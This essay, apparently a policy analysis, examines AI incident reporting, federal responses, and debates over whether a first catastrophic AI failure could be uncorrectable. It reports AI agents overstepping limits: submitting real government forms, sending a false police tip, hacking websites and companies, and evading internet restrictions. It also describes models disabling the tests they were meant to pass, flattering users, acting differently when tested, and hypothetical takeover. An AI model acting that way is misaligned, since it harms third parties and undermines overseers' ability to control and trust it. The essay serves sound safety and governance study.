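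Aviation already uses most of these ideas. Since 1976, for example, American pilots have been able to report near misses with some protection from punishment. Identifying the AI agent responsible for an incident is a newer problem, because agents, unlike aircraft, need not carry anything like a registration number.

Mandatory near-miss reporting could also produce too many reports. The FAA had records of thousands of close encounters near Washington's airport but failed to act on them. If developers had to report every time an agent tried something forbidden, a regulator would need good software and enough staff to find the few reports that mattered.

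### Late detection and late notice

In October Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. The practice copy did not load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

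Another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the company contacted the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, nearly all of which came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website for health insurance statistics, then waited a month to tell the government, according to Fischer and Presta. It did so by emailing a public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so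 only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

A law that gives companies 72 hours after discovery to report an incident would address the delay in Australia but would have made little difference in Philadelphia. To shorten the time before discovery, regulators would have to set standards for monitoring. A deadline that starts at discovery may give a careless company a reason not to look hard for incidents.

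### The federal response

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

The next day, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They were the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The guidance, as Hoefer describes it, defines two kinds of event:

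- A *control incident* happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.
- A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Under these definitions, what OpenAI's staff saw in late May was probably an incident, because the agents had got around a restriction on internet access. Following the guidance would therefore have meant responding more than a month before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the guidance, companies should keep records that nobody can secretly alter. They should also find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The NSA "strongly encourages" organisations to adopt these practices, but they are not legally required to.

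Members of Congress have proposed several laws. On the day OpenAI accepted responsibility, a senator introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which aims to improve the tracking of AI incidents (AIP, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, 2026). Two days later, Rep. Ted Lieu's office described a bill that would require incident reports and let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models (*OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

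The proposal that most resembles aviation's accident investigators is a bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, and there were no reports of a vote by early December. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority that month and that a technology industry group has asked the new Congress to set such standards.

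Five months after the attack, the later steps of the learning loop are the least complete:

| Step | What happened after the Hugging Face incident | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the warnings | Almost eight weeks from the first sighting to the alert that exposed the attack | Slow |
| Disclosure | One day after OpenAI found its agents responsible | Fast |
| Investigation | Reports after 36 days, with OpenAI's handling of the warnings outside the independent one | Fast but incomplete |
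| Recommendations | OpenAI's plan on the same day, the federal practices within three months | Fast |
| Binding rules | No clear federal duty to report by the end of November | Missing |
| Changes in use | OpenAI tightened its own controls, and other companies may choose whether to follow | Fast at OpenAI, voluntary elsewhere |
| Checking the changes | No American agency has the job, though the EU has begun to ask questions | Mostly missing |

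### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In September a group of experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes the argument that the harm so far has been limited but "luck is no substitute for the law". Sam Altman has also cited aviation as the model. In aviation, though, an airline cannot restrict investigators to a particular week or exclude its own response from the investigation.

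The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, investigated cyberattacks much as an AI board could investigate AI incidents. In 2024 it published a very critical report on how Chinese hackers had entered Microsoft's email service. The board could not force companies to hand over evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. A board that Congress created by law would be harder to dismiss, and Congress could also give it the power to demand evidence.

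One objection is that investigations may make companies less candid. A good report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer notes that this would be just as useful to someone suing the company. OpenAI faces this legal risk now, since California's attorney general has opened an investigation of the Hugging Face incident and Alabama's has sent the company a subpoena. Criminal charges are less likely, because the main federal computer hacking law requires proof of intent.

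Congress dealt with this problem in 1934 by barring the use of federal accident reports in lawsuits arising from a crash. It could do the same for AI while leaving victims free to gather evidence in other ways. The European Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing protects companies much less, since a lawyer could still use the facts in the report. But if quickly admitting to an incident excused a company from all consequences, the company would have less reason to prevent incidents.

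A harder problem is that companies control nearly all the evidence. After the Comet crashes, the Royal Navy could raise the wreckage without de Havilland's help. An AI model's training data, internal messages and activity records are on its developer's computers. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. It also suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining would be expensive, and only the developer could easily do it.

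An inquiry can be independent even if it depends on a company's help. Aircraft manufacturers routinely take part in NTSB investigations because they know their aircraft best, but the NTSB leads the investigation and determines the probable cause. A board that investigates AI incidents would need similar authority, and enough specialists to notice if a company had left something out. Hiring them would be difficult, since AI companies pay far more than the government does.

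Lessons from an incident may also become outdated when the model is replaced. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, and shut it down before anyone had finished investigating. If capabilities double every four to seven months, they would double about two to six times during an investigation that took the NTSB's usual one to two years, and a finding about one model's behavior might be useless by the end. The reports on the Hugging Face incident appeared in less than half the time capabilities take to double once.

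Some findings should stay useful for longer. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and a new model trained the same way could learn to do the same. The management failures depend even less on the model, since they closely resemble those that preceded Three Mile Island and the second Comet crash.

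## Whether a first AI failure could be beyond correction

After the AI incidents of 2026, people could still find out what had gone wrong and fix it. Some researchers think a much more capable AI could cause a failure that would leave nobody able to do this.

### From existential risks to the first critical try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), two decades before ChatGPT. He used the term "existential risk" for anything that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. He counted Chernobyl and Bhopal among the disasters that people have learned to manage by trial and error. They were terrible for those affected, but humanity recovered. With an existential disaster, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must foresee the danger and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it.

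One of his examples is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but they had to rely on calculation to find out, because setting off a bomb would have risked the disaster they feared.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied similar reasoning to AI in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky wrote that developers must get it right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned.

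Yudkowsky expected that people would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. Researchers had used a complicated function in neural networks for decades before finding that a very simple one, $\max(x, 0)$, worked much better. He feared that developers would still be using the equivalent of the complicated function when mistakes became fatal.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test," a line Collier quotes in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book. They call for a worldwide halt to developing more advanced AI.

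The argument has three premises:

1. Some failures of a sufficiently capable AI would end people's ability to correct it.
2. Safe behaviour in weaker systems does not guarantee safe behaviour in stronger ones.
3. Developers cross only once from systems that could not cause such a failure to systems that could.

If these claims are true, the protections have to work the first time they face a dangerous system. They could still succeed, depending on how hard the problem is and how much people have learned beforehand.

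The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the crossing more precisely in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), as the first point, if there is one, when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

Developers who can correct an AI today may not be able to correct it later. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, illustrates this with the Viking 1 lander. NASA built the lander to accept software updates by radio, since nobody could go to Mars to repair it. In November 1982, an update meant to help its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Similarly, an AI company that can retrain its models or switch them off could not use those controls to correct a failure that disabled them.

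Yudkowsky distrusts good behaviour in weaker systems because an AI's behaviour may change with its opportunities. He compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A patient thief would repay the ten dollars, and a model with no chance of taking control may likewise behave well because an attempt would fail.

### How the odds depend on the number of failures

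A simple formula shows when learning from failures becomes too dangerous. Suppose that making AI safe takes $n$ serious failures, and each has a chance $q$ of being uncorrectable. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting through all of them is

$$(1-q)^n$$

| Chance that a failure is uncorrectable | 3 failures | 50 failures | 500 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 95% | 61% |
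| 1% | 97% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 86% | 8% | practically 0 |

Aviation could learn from thousands of crashes because practically none of them were uncorrectable. If 1 percent of AI's serious failures were uncorrectable, people could probably learn from a few failures and recover, but hundreds would probably include at least one they couldn't correct.

$q$ may also rise as AI becomes more capable. A stronger model can do more damage before anyone reacts, and people will probably have given it more to run. Suppose $q$ starts at 0.01 percent and doubles after every five failures. The chance of getting through 50 failures is then about 59 percent, close to the result for a constant 1 percent. But most of the danger comes at the end, with an 88 percent chance of getting through the first 40 failures and only a 68 percent chance of getting through the last ten. People might become confident after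 40 recoveries, just as the risk became serious. Better defences could lower $q$, for example by making power grids and laboratories harder to attack.

The formula assumes that failures happen one at a time, but copies of an AI model share weights and therefore have the same faults. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and engineers have plenty of small failures to study. If one event can trigger the fault in every copy, all 1,000 might fail together about once in three years. The average number of failures is the same, but engineers have no small ones to learn from first. The Browns Ferry fire exposed this problem, known as common-cause failure, in reactors.

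Nobody has measured $q$, the probability that a given failure is beyond correction. Every AI failure so far has been correctable, but that is weak evidence that $q$ is low. Fifty correctable failures in a row would show with 95 percent confidence only that $q$ was below about 6 percent. Showing that it was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 in a row, and even those would reveal little about a more capable kind of system.

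Yudkowsky's own view is starker than the formula. He thinks AI cannot cause an uncorrectable failure until it reaches a certain level of capability, and that a misaligned AI above that level will almost certainly cause one. On this view, the number of earlier failures matters mainly for what people learn from them.

### What people can learn from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky's list the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI might abruptly and permanently disempower humanity, and that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he said Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment before that try.

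Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal. They can build small models that show a suspected failure, and they can set standards for understanding a model's inner workings that current methods do not meet. He also rejects the idea of one big leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers would keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increased. He expects AI to be useful enough to greatly speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

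Yudkowsky replies that he never denied people could learn from weaker systems, but he doubts they will learn enough. His example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought propellant vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and then exploded. NASA lost the probe even though it had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics extremely well, and AI developers understand their models far less well than that.

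Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get difficult things right on the first try, such as landing on the Moon. They usually manage it by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 flew to within about nine miles of the Moon's surface, so only the last part of the journey was new.

The two space missions suggest that the size of the last untested step matters more than whether there is one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly argues, in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, that the dispute is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker AI will still apply to stronger AI. He thinks the essay's examples cannot settle this. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic who also commented on the essay, argues that each level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work on weaker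 systems can substantially reduce that chance. If Marks is right, there will be several critical tries, and preparation can improve the odds of each.

Christiano concedes that a company can probably build a profitable AI without solving alignment. This counts against relying on trial and error, because commercial failure will not force the company to solve the problem in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not for scientists.

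The Wright brothers had a stronger incentive. Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, presents their approach of solving control before adding an engine as a model for developing a dangerous technology. Their rival Samuel Langley put power first, and his machine crashed into the water. Crawford also contrasts the brothers with Louis Slotin, a Los Alamos physicist who used a screwdriver to hold apart the parts of a plutonium assembly. The screwdriver slipped, and the radiation killed him.

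Crawford says experts in each field must judge how careful to be, and does not claim that the Wrights' method transfers directly to AI. The method worked because each step limited the harm and closely resembled the next, as the same aerodynamics apply to gliders and powered aeroplanes. AI developers could copy the Wrights by refusing to add capability until they could control what they had, but competition pushes them to do as Langley did and put power before control.

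### Gradual progress and the 2025 book

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in capability. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she expects people to have more than one chance. Some critics add that "first try" is a misleading name for a system that developers would build only after many attempts to align less powerful ones, and that "last try" might be more accurate.

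Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), whose title uses the book's initials. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover when there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Experience from earlier space missions would be very useful, but it wouldn't allow a second attempt. Similarly, developers would learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

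Collier answered in the comments that taking over the world is extremely hard. Designing a biological weapon, for example, might require many slow laboratory experiments, however intelligent the designer. She expects a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but cannot defeat humanity. Failures by such AIs could be serious but correctable.

They also disagree about the book's fictional AI, Sable, which thinks overnight and works out how to escape from its developers. Collier sees this as a sudden change. One of the book's defenders replied that Sable has the same drive that led models in 2025 to rewrite software tests in order to pass them, but with more computing power. Collier asked why, in that case, studying the cheating would not help developers contain Sable.

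Her question is a good one, but gradual progress guarantees less than she suggests, because people also need enough time at the stage where failures are serious but correctable. If AI capabilities double every four to seven months, that stage may end before anyone can turn a lesson from a failure into a rule.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, accepts something like the book's claim for a superintelligence built with today's techniques in today's world. But he writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that the world will have changed by then. He expects that people will have lived with powerful AI for a while and that developers will be used to seeing their models do harmful things. He sees many chances to reduce the risk along the way and complains that the book barely covers them. He still thinks that survival is uncertain and that developers are not on track to justify confidence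 in their systems.

The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 percent. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he recommends many technical and political measures that would each help a little, including ways to slow a very rapid acceleration. He asks how anyone can be confident that all such work will be insufficient, and another commenter asks in response how anyone can be confident that it will be enough.

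Neither kind of confidence seems justified, but a government can have reason for caution without being certain of disaster. The FAA's assumptions about the Boeing 737 MAX implied a roughly 1.6 percent chance of another crash before the software was fixed. Many people now think that was too much risk to accept for one aircraft model, and it is within MacAskill's range for the chance that humans lose control over the future.

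### Warning shots

A warning shot is a failure small enough to correct but alarming enough to make people prevent a larger one. It may need to be quite large to get attention. Congress reorganised American aviation only after the Grand Canyon collision, though there had been dozens of smaller collisions before it. With AI, the failures most likely to make governments act may also be the ones most likely to be impossible to correct.

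Small events are most informative about large ones when both have the same cause. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a much bigger one. Most existential risks have no such milder version. When an AI deletes a customer's files by mistake, engineers learn little about whether a stronger one would deliberately resist being switched off.

People may also ignore the warnings. Christiano doubts there will be any "fire alarm" that makes everyone agree about the danger. In 2019 he gave humanity roughly even odds of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the response to COVID-19 made him more pessimistic. Harms thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most of them change course.

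Sometimes people act on a warning but learn the wrong lesson. After the First World War, France spent heavily on the forts of the Maginot Line, which Yudkowsky thinks would easily have stopped the attacks of that war. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invader long enough for them to send troops. In May 1940 the German army came through the forest faster than the French had planned for, and France fell within weeks.

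An AI company could make a similar mistake. Suppose a model steals a password during a test, and engineers train it until it stops. If the model has learned only to avoid stealing passwords, the engineers have removed the warning sign but not its cause, and a more capable version may find another forbidden way to reach the same goal.

The Hugging Face attack prompted calls for a slowdown but had not led to a new federal law by early December 2026. In a newsletter item subtitled "After the warning shots come the pleas", Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees have asked the United States to help them pace AI progress.

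A warning must also come early enough. If one came two years before AI could cause a failure that couldn't be corrected, a law passed as quickly as the 1986 chemical right-to-know Act would arrive just in time. One passed as quickly as the 1958 Federal Aviation Act would be about two months late, and a rule that took as long as OSHA's process safety rule would be five years late.

### Substitutes for failure

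Every lesson people learn without a serious failure reduces $n$. If 1 percent of failures are uncorrectable, cutting $n$ from 50 to 10 raises the chance of avoiding an uncorrectable one from 61 to 90 percent. Making each failure five times less likely to be uncorrectable would help about as much.

Testing before release is the most obvious substitute, but it can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of finding the fault. If the model is then released and users have 100 million conversations with it a day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times a day.

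Staged release would help here. If the company first gave the model to 1 percent of users, the fault would appear about ten times a day, and engineers could correct it before most people had access. But it does not protect against harm a model does inside the company before release. It also works poorly if the danger depends on how widely people use the model, because the first small group would see no sign of it.

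Researchers can also deliberately produce a failure in a weaker model, much as biologists in the 1970s tested whether altered bacteria could infect mice. For example, they might train a small model to hide a harmful goal and check whether their methods can find it. In a 2022 list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky accepts that such experiments could help but points out that researchers must predict which problems will appear later, reproduce them early, and find solutions that still work in stronger systems. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, only about half of the problems would get through all three.

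Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only after AIs have become able to deceive their developers. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can study those problems in an AI that is not hiding them. This is a good answer for problems that appear while people are still in control, but it is less helpful for those that appear only when an AI really could replace its operators. Yudkowsky thinks problems of that kind are possible too.

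A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. European chemical plants already have to produce something similar. An AI company might argue that its model cannot cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Tests can support a claim of inability fairly well, since evaluators can ask the model to attempt the dangerous task and help it as much as possible. But a company most needs a good argument when its model becomes capable of causing a disaster, and it can then no longer claim inability.

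A safety case also depends on the knowledge behind it, and even experts can miss something. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives the example of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The explosion was about three times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. Nobody can yet predict a large AI model's behavior nearly as well as those physicists could predict a bomb's.

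### Whether test results carry over to real use

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that test results carry over to real use fairly well for common behaviour in ordinary conditions. In September 2025 Collier pointed out that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and was very rarely openly hostile to them, unlike the 2023 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney. Developers had largely trained out that hostility, and it mostly did not return in use.

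They did less well with problems they were not looking for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in its standard tests, but withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for flattery. Harms also mentions chatbots that encouraged delusions and coding models that quietly disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

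Capability tests can mislead people too. METR's tests made AI look more capable than it proved to be in OpenAI's everyday research, so a regulator relying on them would be too careful. It would be much worse if a test made a dangerous model look incapable.

Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Anyone testing an AI for dangerous abilities therefore needs to contain it as well as ask it good questions.

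MacAskill has argued that developers can test models in many environments. A commenter on *A reply to MacAskill* objected that developers cannot test a model in the environments that matter. They cannot safely give an AI a real chance to take control of the world to see whether it does. They could simulate such a chance, but the result would be convincing only if the model believed the simulation was real, and researchers have found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.
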